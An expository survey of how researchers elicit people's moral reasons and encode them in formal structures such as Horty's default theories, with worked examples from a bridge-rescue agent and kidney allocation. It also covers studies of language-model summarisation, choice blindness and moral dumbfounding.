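# Eliciting People's Moral Reasons and Priorities and Putting Them into Formal Structures

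## What a normative reason is and how a formal structure represents it

People usually justify or challenge a decision by pointing to facts. A nurse objects to an early discharge because the patient lives alone. A planner defends a road closure because children cross there on the way to school. Philosophers call such facts normative reasons. They count for or against an act, and other facts can outweigh them. Researchers in several fields collect these reasons from people and put them into structures precise enough to derive verdicts from. Moral philosophers study what a reason is, and logicians study how conclusions follow from conflicting reasons. Specialists in artificial intelligence and law model the reasons courts give for their rulings. Requirements engineers, who find out what a system must do before anyone builds it, contribute methods for questioning people. Much of the recent demand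 for this work comes from machine ethics, which tries to build systems that behave ethically.

A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by a decision or must answer for it, and whose reasons somebody wants to gather. A reason rule has the form "if fact X holds, that favours act Y". Such a rule is defeasible, meaning that further facts may overturn its conclusion. A priority ranks one reason rule above another for cases where they conflict. A reason theory is a set of reason rules together with its priorities. A verdict is the overall judgement that an act is required, permitted or forbidden.

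### Reasons and their neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains normative reasons using the example of telling a joke. The fact that the joke is funny may be a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a reason not to. With a little more detail, the same example also distinguishes reasons from five things that people easily confuse with them.

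Ana is at dinner with her manager and her friend Ben, and she knows a funny story in which Ben looks foolish. Two facts are normative reasons here: the story would amuse the table, and it would embarrass Ben. Ana would rather tell it than keep quiet, and that ranking is her preference. Ben's embarrassment matters because of a value, consideration for a friend's feelings, which isn't tied to any particular act or occasion. "Don't get laughs at a friend's expense" is a principle, and it applies to future dinners too. The verdict, once everything is weighed, is that Ana ought to keep quiet. She does keep quiet, but her motive is worry that her manager will think her frivolous, not concern for Ben.

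Someone who recorded what Ana did would have the right verdict but learn nothing about the reason for it. Asking her might not help much either, since people often explain themselves by reporting their motives. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference between motives and normative reasons with a finance minister who may introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, or because it will profit the minister's husband's low-sugar drinks company. Only the effect on obesity is a normative reason for the minister to act.

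People's motives can also differ from their normative reasons because they believe something false or don't know a relevant fact. Parfit describes a person who jumps into a canal because of a false belief. The belief gave the person a motive, but there was no normative reason to jump. If the canal was frozen and the person didn't notice, the ice was a reason not to jump, but it didn't affect their motives. An interviewer faces both problems, because stakeholders will cite "facts" that are false and leave out facts they don't know.

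Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give facts the agent doesn't know. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Judith Thomson, flipping a light switch will, through a freak coincidence, burn the neighbour. If all facts count, the person at the switch ought not to flip it. Many find this hard to accept because no one could have foreseen the harm, so some philosophers hold that only facts within the agent's view affect what the agent ought to do. Formal structures mostly avoid the dispute because they use whatever list of facts someone supplies.

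People also speak loosely about reasons when they name a birthday, the weather or a wish as their reason for a trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can restate each as a clause beginning with "that", such as "that it is your birthday" or "that the weather will be nice". This restatement is the first step of formalisation, because such a clause can be true or false and can therefore serve as the premise of a rule.

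Preferences need separate treatment because so much existing work collects them instead of reasons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are a result of deliberation rather than an input to it. They also criticize common methods of training AI systems for failing to distinguish a judgement about one particular norm from an overall preference. Ana can prefer overall to tell the story and still fully agree that it would be unkind to Ben. A form that asked only which option she preferred would not record that agreement.

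None of this settles what makes a fact a reason. Some philosophers treat the notion as primitive. Others explain it through the role of reasons in determining what one ought to do, their role in good deliberation, or their connection to ends that people desire or that are valuable. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, sees this variety as an advantage because people with different moral theories, or none, can still name reasons. That seems right for collecting reasons, but it is less clear that the finished structure stays neutral between moral theories, since whoever builds it must still decide which of the collected statements to include and how to rank them.

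### Why verdicts are not enough

Suppose all of Ana's friends agree that she should keep quiet. Their agreement is enough to guide her that evening, but it gives no guidance about the next dinner, which Ben won't attend and where nobody knows him. A friend who objected on Ben's account may no longer object, while one who objected because the manager dislikes gossip still will. Their disagreement about the second dinner is predictable only from their reasons, since they gave the same verdict about the first.

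Dargasz designs software agents so that reasons carry over between situations in this way. An agent that decides by reason rules derives the same obligations whenever the morally relevant facts are the same, and changes in irrelevant details do not alter its behaviour. Dargasz calls this property moral robustness. It holds only to the extent that the list of relevant facts is complete. Some philosophers think that the force of a reason depends on which other considerations are present. If they are right, a reason that someone gave in one setting is good evidence about similar settings, but it may not apply there.

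Reasons also let critics specify what they object to. Suppose an agent delivering a parcel passes a drowning person without stopping. It may have failed to treat the drowning as a reason at all, or it may have recognised the reason but ranked another consideration higher. The verdict "that was wrong" doesn't distinguish between these failures, though the first calls for a new rule and the second for a new ranking. Stakeholders who disagree can likewise use reasons to find out whether they dispute a fact, the relevance of a fact, or a priority.

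Reasons also justify decisions. A why-question asks for reasons just as a who-question asks for persons, as Joris Hulstijn and Leendert van der Torre observe in a talk summarised in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues' report of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. Repeating the verdict therefore doesn't answer someone who loses out under a decision and asks why. How much an answer is worth depends on the reasons behind it. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) call an act justified when the reasons the agent has favour it, and justifiable when the reasons there actually are favour it. A structure built from stakeholders' statements can produce verdicts that are justified, in this weaker, internal sense, just by working as designed, but whether they are justifiable depends on whether the stakeholders were right.

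### The acquisition problem

Acquiring normative information and representing it in a form machines can use is a central open problem, according to the Viennese research fund WWTF's description of a project led by the logician Agata Ciabattoni, the philosopher John Horty and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. There are two obvious approaches, and both have serious drawbacks.

Experts can write the rules by hand. Anyone can then read them, trace a verdict back to the rule that produced it and correct that rule. But writing the rules takes a lot of work, even where a written code already exists. Louise Dennis, whose work on formalising the UK Highway Code also appears in the report by Ciabattoni and colleagues, found that some of the code's rules, such as the instruction to be considerate to other road users, depend on norms the code doesn't state. The code also permits things that would ordinarily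 be unacceptable, such as driving at night without headlights in well-lit areas. Whoever formalises the code has to fill in what is missing, using general knowledge of how people ought to drive. For most of the matters on which stakeholders have moral views, no code exists.

The alternative is a system that learns from data. It can draw on far more examples than any team could encode, but it usually stores what it learns as numbers, without explicit reasons. Baum and colleagues have in mind reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If designers reward rescues and penalise collisions, the sizes of the rewards and penalties determine how the agent resolves every conflict between the two, and it gives no explicit justification for its choice. Olson raises a different worry with the example of the chatbot Tay, which seemed to pick up unethical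 beliefs from the people who talked to it. The norms of a system that learns purely from the behaviour around it depend entirely on its training, so it has no basis for rejecting what it has learned. Better tools for inspecting such a system would address its opacity but not this dependence on training.

Proposals for a middle way keep the readable rules but change how a system acquires them. The WWTF project aims to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, automatically into a form that a system can both use and explain. Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit borrow from the common law, in which judges build up rules case by case. Both approaches need a target format that a single human statement can add to and from which a verdict follows by fixed steps.

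### Horty's default theory

The most widely used format of this kind comes from *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2012), which aims to explain how reasons interact to support an action or a conclusion. Horty starts from default logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning with generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". A reason rule is what logicians call a default. In Horty's account, a reason is the premise of a default that applies in the circumstances.

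A fixed priority default theory is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩. W is a set of ordinary statements that give the background facts. D is a set of reason rules of the form X → Y, where X is the premise and Y is the conclusion. The relation < is a strict partial order on the rules, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ has priority over δ. Because the order is strict, no rule has priority over itself. It is also partial, so two rules may be unranked relative to each other, which matters in practice because stakeholders rarely rank everything.

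*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic* that illustrates the definitions. People ought to return what they have borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Let the return rule be Borrowed → Return and the madness rule be OwnerMad → ¬Return, where ¬ means "not", and let the madness rule have priority.

A scenario S is any subset of D, and can be thought of as the rules a reasoner proposes to act on. For a single rule δ, Prem(δ) is the premise and Conc(δ) is the conclusion. Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the rules in S, and ⊢ means "logically entails". Four definitions classify the rules relative to S.

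- Triggered(S) contains every δ in D such that W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ). The premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions already accepted. If W contains only Borrowed, the return rule is triggered and the madness rule is idle.
- Conflicted(S) contains every δ in D such that W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ). What the reasoner already accepts rules out the conclusion. For someone who has accepted the madness rule, the return rule is conflicted.
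- Defeated(S) contains every δ in D for which there is some δ′ in Triggered(S) with δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ). A stronger rule applies and points the other way.
- Binding(S) contains every δ in D that is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated.

A scenario S is proper when S = Binding(S), meaning that S contains exactly the rules that are binding for a reasoner who acts on S. While the owner is sane, the only proper scenario contains just the return rule. Once OwnerMad is added to W, the only proper scenario contains just the madness rule, and the duty to return the weapon disappears although no one has deleted anything. This can't happen in classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

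A rule is conflicted when it clashes with rules the reasoner has accepted, whatever their rank. It is defeated when a higher-ranked rule that opposes it is triggered, even if the reasoner has not accepted that rule. Declining to accept a strong reason therefore does not stop it from defeating weaker reasons that oppose it.

Oddly, this last feature lets a defeated rule keep defeating another. Suppose a friend invites you to lunch, your manager tells you to skip lunch and write a report, and the director tells you to leave the report alone, each taking priority over the one before. The director's instruction defeats the manager's, but the manager's rule is still triggered and so still defeats the friend's invitation. The only proper scenario contains the director's rule alone, even though the order to skip lunch no longer stands. The review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical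 Reviews describes the first chapter's definition as provisional, although Horty uses the resulting logic for the rest of the book.

Horty's lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, raise two further complications. First, a scenario can satisfy the equation S = Binding(S) through circular reasoning. With the rule A → A and no facts in W, the scenario containing that rule satisfies the equation because the rule supplies its own premise, but nobody should believe A on that ground. Horty therefore calls scenarios that satisfy the equation "stable" and reserves "proper" for those whose rules can also be traced back to the facts without circularity. The two notions coincide when every premise is an observed fact and every conclusion is an act, as in most moral examples. Second, some theories have no proper scenario. If one rule supports A unconditionally and a stronger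 rule treats A as a reason for ¬A, accepting the weaker rule triggers the stronger one, which defeats it. If the weaker rule is rejected, the stronger one is not triggered, so nothing defeats the weaker rule.

### The bridge

Baum and colleagues apply the theory to a small simulated world in which a software agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge from one shore to another. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it knocks that person in. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out.

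The reason theory has two rules. The wait rule is OnBridge → Wait, and the rescue rule is Drowning → Rescue. If only one of the two facts holds, the corresponding rule forms the only proper scenario. If both hold and the agent can do both things, the only proper scenario contains both rules. The hard case is the one in which the person on the bridge stands between the agent and the person in the water. The background facts are then

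W = {OnBridge, Drowning, ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue)}.

The last item, which is neither a reason nor a priority, records that the two acts exclude each other. The agent computes this by comparing the possible next steps. A rescue has to begin with a step toward the water, and waiting rules out that step, so no single step begins both. Baum and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which steps begin which acts. How a stakeholder words an act can also determine whether there is a conflict. For example, Dargasz later replaces "wait" with an obligation to push nobody into the water, which leaves the agent free to move whenever the way is clear.

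With two rules there are four scenarios to check. Both premises are in W, so both rules are triggered in all four.

| Scenario S | Conflicted rules | Binding rules, no priority | Binding rules, rescue above wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | wait, rescue | rescue |
| {wait} | rescue | wait (proper) | none |
| {rescue} | wait | rescue (proper) | rescue (proper) |
| {wait, rescue} | both | none | none |

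Without a priority between the rules, neither is conflicted in the empty scenario, so both are binding. The empty scenario is therefore not proper, because it does not equal its set of binding rules. If the agent accepts only the wait rule, Wait and ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue) together entail ¬Rescue, so the rescue rule is conflicted. Only the wait rule is binding, which makes {wait} proper. By the same argument, {rescue} is proper. Accepting both rules contradicts W, and since a contradiction entails everything, including ¬Wait and ¬Rescue, both rules are conflicted and neither is binding. The agent of Baum and colleagues picks one of the two proper scenarios at random, and if it picks {wait}, the program removes the step toward the water from its options.

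If the rescue rule ranks above the wait rule, the wait rule is defeated in every scenario, because the rescue rule is triggered in all of them and its conclusion together with W entails ¬Wait. The scenario {wait} then has no binding rules and is no longer proper, which leaves {rescue} as the only proper scenario. The reverse ranking would leave only {wait}.

This result depends on including W in the definition of defeat. In his slides, Horty omits it and states the condition as Conc(δ′) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ). Under that version the priority would have no effect in the bridge case, because "rescue" contradicts "wait" only given where people are standing. The version with W, which Baum and colleagues use, is the one to adopt when stakeholders state their reasons in everyday terms and circumstances make those reasons conflict.

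The calculation takes the ranking as given. Baum and colleagues find it intuitively convincing that an agent with this theory acts on good reasons. Others will object to pushing a bystander into dangerous water to save someone else. Dargasz concedes that intuitions shift with the chance of a collision, the harm it would cause and the time left for the rescue. A fixed ranking of two rules doesn't account for these factors unless someone writes them into the premises.

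### From proper scenarios to an ought

Each proper scenario generates an extension, which consists of everything that follows logically from W together with the conclusions of the scenario's rules. When there is only one extension, the agent ought to perform the acts it contains. If the rescue rule has the highest priority, the extension contains Rescue and ¬Wait, so rescuing is required and waiting is forbidden. Only acts count as oughts because the extension also contains the background facts, and it would be absurd to conclude that someone ought to be drowning.

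Horty offers two readings for cases with several extensions. On the conflict account, one ought to do an act if it belongs to at least one extension. On the disjunctive account, the act must belong to every extension. Baum and colleagues swap the labels when they define the two accounts, and Dargasz repeats the swap, but the disjunctive reading that Baum and colleagues then apply to their agent matches Horty's.

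The two accounts give different results in the bridge case when neither reason has priority. One extension contains Wait and ¬Rescue, and the other contains Rescue and ¬Wait. On the conflict account, the agent ought to wait, ought to rescue, ought not to wait and ought not to rescue, but it never follows that the agent ought to both wait and rescue. On the disjunctive account, the agent ought to do one or the other, because "Wait or Rescue" follows in both extensions, but has no duty to wait and no duty to rescue. The disjunctive account fits the ordinary view of the joke, which is that if neither reason defeats the other, Ana may tell it, but it is not true that she ought to.

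Piazza and Sabatini favour the permissive reading for norms because they think a sceptical reasoner would discard too many genuine obligations. Horty's slides also contain a problem for the stricter reading. Suppose your parents have half a million dollars each. Your brother, who is reliable, says that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister, equally reliable, says that your mother is leaving her money to her and your father is leaving his to you. Both stories imply that you will inherit half a million, so that conclusion holds in every extension. But your brother and sister contradict each other about both parents, and both may be wrong, so it would be rash to spend money in expectation of the inheritance.

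"Wait or rescue" has the same structure, since each half rests on a reason that the other scenario rejects. If there is a third option that neither advisor considered, such as calling to the person on the bridge to step aside, the disjunction has less support than its presence in every extension suggests. The conflict account is useful for gathering reasons because it keeps an unresolved conflict visible, but the disjunctive account is more useful to an agent that has to act now.

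### Other structures

Default theories have three alternatives. One is a weighted structure, which compares the combined weight of the reasons for an act with that of the reasons against it, and the heavier side determines the verdict. Knoks and van der Torre, in *Reason-Based Detachment*, study which principles such balancing should obey, starting from a method that only counts the reasons on each side.

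A case base is a set of decided cases, each with its factors (features that always favour the same side), its outcome and the reason the decision-maker gave. New decisions must respect the priorities implicit in the old ones, so nobody needs to write a complete set of rules in advance.

An argument graph has arguments as nodes and an arrow wherever one argument attacks another. A further rule determines which sets of arguments can be accepted together, and the verdict follows from those sets.

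## Asking people for their reasons, and how far the answers can be trusted

All of these structures need people's statements as input, because few moral norms are written down. Markovich, Najjar and van der Torre, in *New-Generation AIs Reasoning about Norms and Values*, add that people sometimes follow such norms without consciously reflecting on them. Someone therefore has to ask people for their reasons, and the form of the question affects which parts of a reason theory the answers can supply.

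Kidney allocation is a useful example because one group of researchers has studied it with both interviews and repeated surveys. A donated kidney is often compatible with several patients, and doctors or hospitals must decide who gets it.

### Four ways of asking

Open questions let people say what matters and why. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes allocation rules. The interviewers began by asking which features of a patient should matter and which should not. Almost everyone brought up age without prompting, and almost everyone ruled out race, gender and religion. Answers to open questions supply premises for reason rules in people's own words and identify facts that people want the rules to ignore.

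The answers are rarely complete, though. Three participants mentioned lifestyle, such as healthy habits, without being prompted. Eight more called past smoking and drinking relevant when the interviewers asked about them. Some may only have been agreeing with a suggestion, but an open question alone would have missed all eight. Open questions also reveal little about priorities, because they don't set one reason against another.

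Asking for exceptions ("when would this not hold?") is a way to find the limits of a reason someone has already given. Suppose a participant favours patients who have children to support. "Not if the children are grown up" narrows the premise of the rule, and two participants in the kidney interviews did limit it to young dependents. "Not if the other patient will die this month" adds an opposing reason and ranks it higher. "Not if the children live with someone else and never see the patient" is arguably an undercutter, a fact that removes the force of the reason instead of outweighing it. These answers sound alike, so the interviewer needs to ask a further question to tell them apart. People also name only the exceptions that occur to them. A default doesn't have to list its exceptions in advance, but the theory will still give the wrong verdict when an unmentioned exception comes up.

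A concrete case can bring two reasons into conflict. Keswani and colleagues used a short program to pick two features that each participant had called relevant and describe two patients who differed only in those features. One patient might have three dependents and one year on the waiting list, and the other no dependents and seven years. The participant's choice and explanation supply two reason rules and some evidence about which has priority. They don't show how far that priority extends, since someone who thinks seven years outweigh three dependents may not think two years do. Participants can also respond to something a person or machine has just done, in which case their objection supplies the reason.

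A person's explanation of a choice matters as much as the choice itself. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who told a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". Two candidate replies both asked politely for clarification, and the rater preferred the longer one. The rater wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. From the choice alone, an observer might have concluded that the rater likes detail.

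A language model could combine these formats in a conversation and ask thousands of people follow-up questions. It would need a scheme for working out what is missing from their answers. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and illustrates it with a debate about protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should add them. The grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer injuries, and the warrant, often left unstated, is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier limits the claim (to busy corridors, say), and a rebuttal gives conditions under which the claim fails, such as when a lane would block ambulances.

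These roles correspond fairly well to the parts of a reason theory. The grounds supply the fact, the claim supplies the act, and the warrant explains why the fact bears on the act. If a person has given only grounds and a claim, the obvious next question is why the grounds matter. GroundWork applies the scheme to documents, but an interviewer could use it too. The format's weakness is that the model chooses the follow-up questions and usually writes the summary, so some of what enters the theory may come from the model.

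### From one sentence to a rule

Suppose a participant compares two patients, one of whom has waited two years, and says of the other, "She's been waiting six years and she'll die if we leave it much longer, so it has to go to her." Turning this statement into a rule of the form X → Y takes four decisions.

The interviewer first has to choose which fact to use. Keswani and colleagues found that people who agreed that waiting time matters had different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had been ill or on dialysis, and some thought it fair that those who had waited longest should go first. Several people gave more than one of these reasons. A waiting time of "six years" could therefore refer to a place in a queue or to a period of illness.

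The next decision is how to describe the act. "It has to go to her" could mean giving her this kidney or moving her up the list. Only the first conflicts directly with giving this kidney to the other patient. "Has to" also sounds like a verdict, but people often say this when they have only one reason in mind. It is safer to record that the fact favours the act and use the theory to derive the verdict.

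It is also unclear how general the rule is. It might cover anyone who has waited six years, anyone past some threshold, or whichever patient has waited longer. Keswani and colleagues told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants then counted waiting time only once it reached that range. One spoke of "hitting that 5 year mark where you know morbidity becomes an issue". Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear treatments for at least some features.

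Finally, the sentence contains a prediction that she will die soon, which doctors can check and may revise. This prediction belongs among the background facts W. The moral claim that a high risk of death favours giving someone the kidney belongs among the reason rules D. If the interviewer merges the two into "six years' waiting favours treatment", a mistaken prediction will keep affecting verdicts after doctors have corrected it.

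Two rules that fit the sentence are:

- the queue rule, LongestOnList(x) → Give(x)
- the dialysis rule, FiveYearsOnDialysis(x) → Give(x)

In each case below there is one kidney, so W also states that the two patients can't both receive it.

| Case | Verdict from the queue rule | Verdict from the dialysis rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: six years on the list and on dialysis. Bo: two years of both. | Ada | Ada |
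| Cem: four years on the list, not yet on dialysis. Dee: one year on the list, seven on dialysis. | Cem | Dee |

Each rule applies to exactly one patient in each case, so each theory has a single proper scenario and a definite verdict. The theories give the same verdict about Ada, the patient the participant was discussing, but opposite verdicts about Cem and Dee. The original sentence doesn't settle which rule is right. The interviewer could ask whether the participant would say the same about someone who had been on the list for six years but never needed dialysis. The participant might also hold both rules, in which case the theory contains both and, without a priority between them, has two proper scenarios for Cem and Dee. A template with a separate slot for each decision would at least stop the interviewer from making one without noticing.

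### An early study of default assumptions

Requirements engineers were working on this problem well before language models could help. In *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements*, Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2012) use the example of an imaginary company that ships fragile goods. An employee trusts a transport firm to be punctual because it owns its vehicles. This reasoning is a default, and an engineer who records only "the firm must be punctual" will miss it. According to Burnay and colleagues, stakeholders leave defaults unsaid because they think them irrelevant, don't want to share them or don't know they are using them. Asking about one default often uncovers another. The employee's belief that the firm owns its vehicles may itself rest only on the assumption that they would normally appear in its accounts. The engineer should keep asking until the answer is something the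 stakeholder knows rather than assumes.

Burnay and colleagues then offer a checklist for finding out when a default holds. It covers the things involved, the rules that apply to them, place and time, purposes, relationships, and the amount of detail available. In the shipping example, the checklist narrows the punctuality rule to European freight companies that fly, meet a quality charter, don't collaborate with competitors and use vehicles no more than three years old.

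To test the checklist, the researchers gave 260 students a story about trains and boats. Both have their own infrastructure, and transport with its own infrastructure is usually reliable. A year later the trains are running late and damaging goods. The students were asked whether boats could still be trusted. Someone who applies the default says yes, because the trouble with trains is irrelevant to boats. The questionnaires varied one element of the story at a time and produced about 1,000 decisions. The share of students who applied the default fell from 44% when the story was set in present-day Belgium to 7% when it was set in 2025, then 13 years in the future. It fell from 50% to 13% when trains and boats collaborated closely instead of competing, and from 79% to 9% when the students read that the two worked in very similar ways. Changes in each of the six dimensions had statistically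 significant effects.

The experiment supports recording the circumstances in which someone states a rule. It is weaker evidence for the checklist as an interviewing tool, because the researchers supplied the default instead of asking students to state their own. Some variations also gave students new evidence, since trouble with trains is a good reason to doubt boats if the two work much alike. Although all six groups started from the same story, the share applying the default to it ranged from 33% to 79%, so only comparisons within a group mean much. The default was about delivery services, and a moral one might hold up better or worse.

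### Language models as translators

Recent systems have a language model do the translation. Bell and colleagues wanted to turn a very large number of written reasons into a short "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Their system first has a model rewrite each person's reason as one or more general principles. It then converts the principles into numerical vectors, groups those with similar meanings and has a model summarise the most central members of each group. To score a summary, another model uses it to predict which reply people preferred in the original data. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of relevant cases plus nine, which penalises principles that rarely apply. Five of the final ten principles come from this process, and the other five come from a survey in which people described how AI systems should behave in general.

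Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people to evaluate the results. Of these, 51 compared the full list with one that a similar, older method had derived from preferences alone, without written reasons. Forty-one of them personally preferred the new list, and 43 judged it better grounded morally, while 2 judged the other list better grounded. The remaining 50 people rated principles one at a time. They showed no significant preference for principles from either list, and rated those from the older method slightly higher on fairness.

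The written reasons may not explain the new list's success. Many participants said they preferred it for its attention to safety, ethics or fairness, and these themes appear far more often in the general survey than in the reasons people gave for particular choices. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the survey records and 0.7% of the reasons. Testing a third list, built only from the written reasons, would help to show how much they contributed. The raters also hadn't written those reasons, so the study measured whether people approve of the principles, not whether the model had understood the original writers. Bell and colleagues describe the principles as candidates that stakeholders should still discuss and ratify. The list is also incomplete as a reason theory, because it has no priorities for cases where the principles conflict.

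Argument extraction keeps more of the structure. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a text into a graph. The model picks out the statements that belong to the argument and identifies the main conclusion. It then looks for statements that support or attack that conclusion, and repeats the search for each one it finds. Later steps add unstated premises and separate undercutters from direct attacks. If someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained, the reply that the lawn is dry directly attacks the premise. The reply that the sprinkler ran all night is an undercutter, because it accepts the premise but blocks the inference.

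One of their own examples shows how easily a prediction can be mistaken for a moral claim. The writer argues that a teacher "will have to" pass all the students, because failing students drop out and the college wants their fees. The system changes the conclusion to say that the teacher "must" pass them, and adds an unstated premise that the teacher is "obliged or compelled" to follow the board and so will pass the students. The original reads most naturally as a cynical prediction about what pressure will achieve. Someone reading only the graph could take it as a claim about the teacher's duty, and a reason rule based on that reading would attribute to the writer a view that the writer may well be mocking.

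Pirozelli and colleagues checked the graphs by hand against arguments from a textbook and ran the system on existing datasets. They judge that it recovers argument structure adequately and performs reasonably on the datasets. An error rate is hard to interpret here because none of the datasets marks unstated premises and they differ over what counts as a component or a relation, so a graph can be right under one scheme and wrong under another. Neither test involved asking a writer whether the graph matched what they had meant.

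GroundWork gives the user more control. Its model can suggest changes to an argument, but a person must accept them before they take effect. The system also keeps the material extracted from the documents separate from the working argument, so users can correct an extraction error without altering the original record. Vink and colleagues tried it with four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and found that similar graphs could represent quite different reasoning. The experts also distinguished the role of a piece of evidence from its standing, which depended on factors such as its authority and how recent it was. Four people are too few to estimate how often users accept a suggestion that misstates their view.

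### Would people notice a wrong summary?

An experiment that long predates these systems suggests that they often wouldn't. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people saw general moral principles and others saw current issues, such as government surveillance of e-mail. When they turned the first page over, a lightly glued slip came off and exposed altered versions of some statements. For example, "ought to be forbidden" became "ought to be permitted", while the person's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked each person to read some answers aloud, including two that were now the opposite of what the person had said minutes earlier. The experimenter summed up the position with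 a question such as "so you do agree that...?" and asked for an explanation.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed statements on current issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged which side each recorded explanation supported. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. A lack of opinions doesn't explain these results, since the undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original rating was at an end of the scale (1 or 9), and those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals.

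The experimenter's summary is the most worrying part for anyone collecting reasons. Reading a position back and asking the person to confirm it is a standard check, and the easiest one for a language model to carry out. In this experiment the check failed about half the time, even though the errors were much larger than a subtle change of wording. A fluent explanation was also no proof that the person had held the view before the interview. People who rated a statement more strongly caught more reversals, and politically active people caught more when the statements concerned current issues, which suggests that these people are more reliable.

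Later evidence suggests that people may keep some trace of their original view. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about reversed answers even when they didn't notice the reversal. Their voting intentions didn't change, in contrast to an earlier Swedish result. An interviewer could therefore ask how confident people are in each recorded reason and return to the doubtful ones. It is uncertain how well this would work, because Hall and colleagues found no drop in confidence in an earlier experiment in which they switched people's choices of jam and tea.

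### People who seem to have no reasons

The opposite problem arises when people are sure of a verdict but can't defend it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported this in 2000 and called it moral dumbfounding. They told 31 students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged every reason the students gave for disapproving. The share who called the act acceptable rose from 20% to 32%, but many people ended up saying that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that a quick feeling of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards. If that is generally true, people's stated reasons are a poor guide to how they will judge the next case.

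Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped stating them. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the students rated the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer at 25 and the claim that nobody would face bad consequences at 20. People who don't believe the act was harmless have an ordinary reason to object to it.

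In a second study, Royzman and colleagues repeated the challenging interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet when asked directly, all 21 still doubted that the act would be free of bad consequences. Most of those who had to explain the mismatch said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. The researchers conclude that the interview had little effect on people's beliefs but greatly changed what they were willing to say.

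A third study, with 53 students, looked for people who truly lacked a reason. Only 14 both accepted that the story was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of those 14 had disapproved of the act. After individual interviews, only one student still condemned it and could not reconcile that verdict with his other answers.

The estimate of 1 in 53 depends on a generous view of what counts as a reason. That view counts "incest is simply wrong" as a reason, while Haidt and his colleagues treated such statements as signs of dumbfounding. A reason theory can accommodate these statements easily, because a rule needs a premise, such as "they are siblings", and a conclusion, but no deeper justification. But such a rule gives an interviewer little guidance on unusual cases, such as siblings who grew up apart and don't know they are related. Royzman and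 colleagues also accept that people may infer harm from their sense that an act is wrong, so the belief in harm may come after the verdict. All the samples were small groups of students.

Giving reasons also seems to take mental effort. Haidt and Björklund (2008), quoted in the teaching notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, describe a follow-up in which half of the participants had to perform an attention task during the interview. These participants showed more dumbfounding, but their judgements didn't change. Interviewers who want people's reasons should therefore avoid time pressure and arguing back, at least until they have recorded the first answer.

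### Asking the same question again

Even without tricks or pressure, people don't always repeat their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten survey sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices between two kidney patients. Six of these choices, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial, appeared in every session with the layout changed. The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated choice, so it can't fall below 50%.

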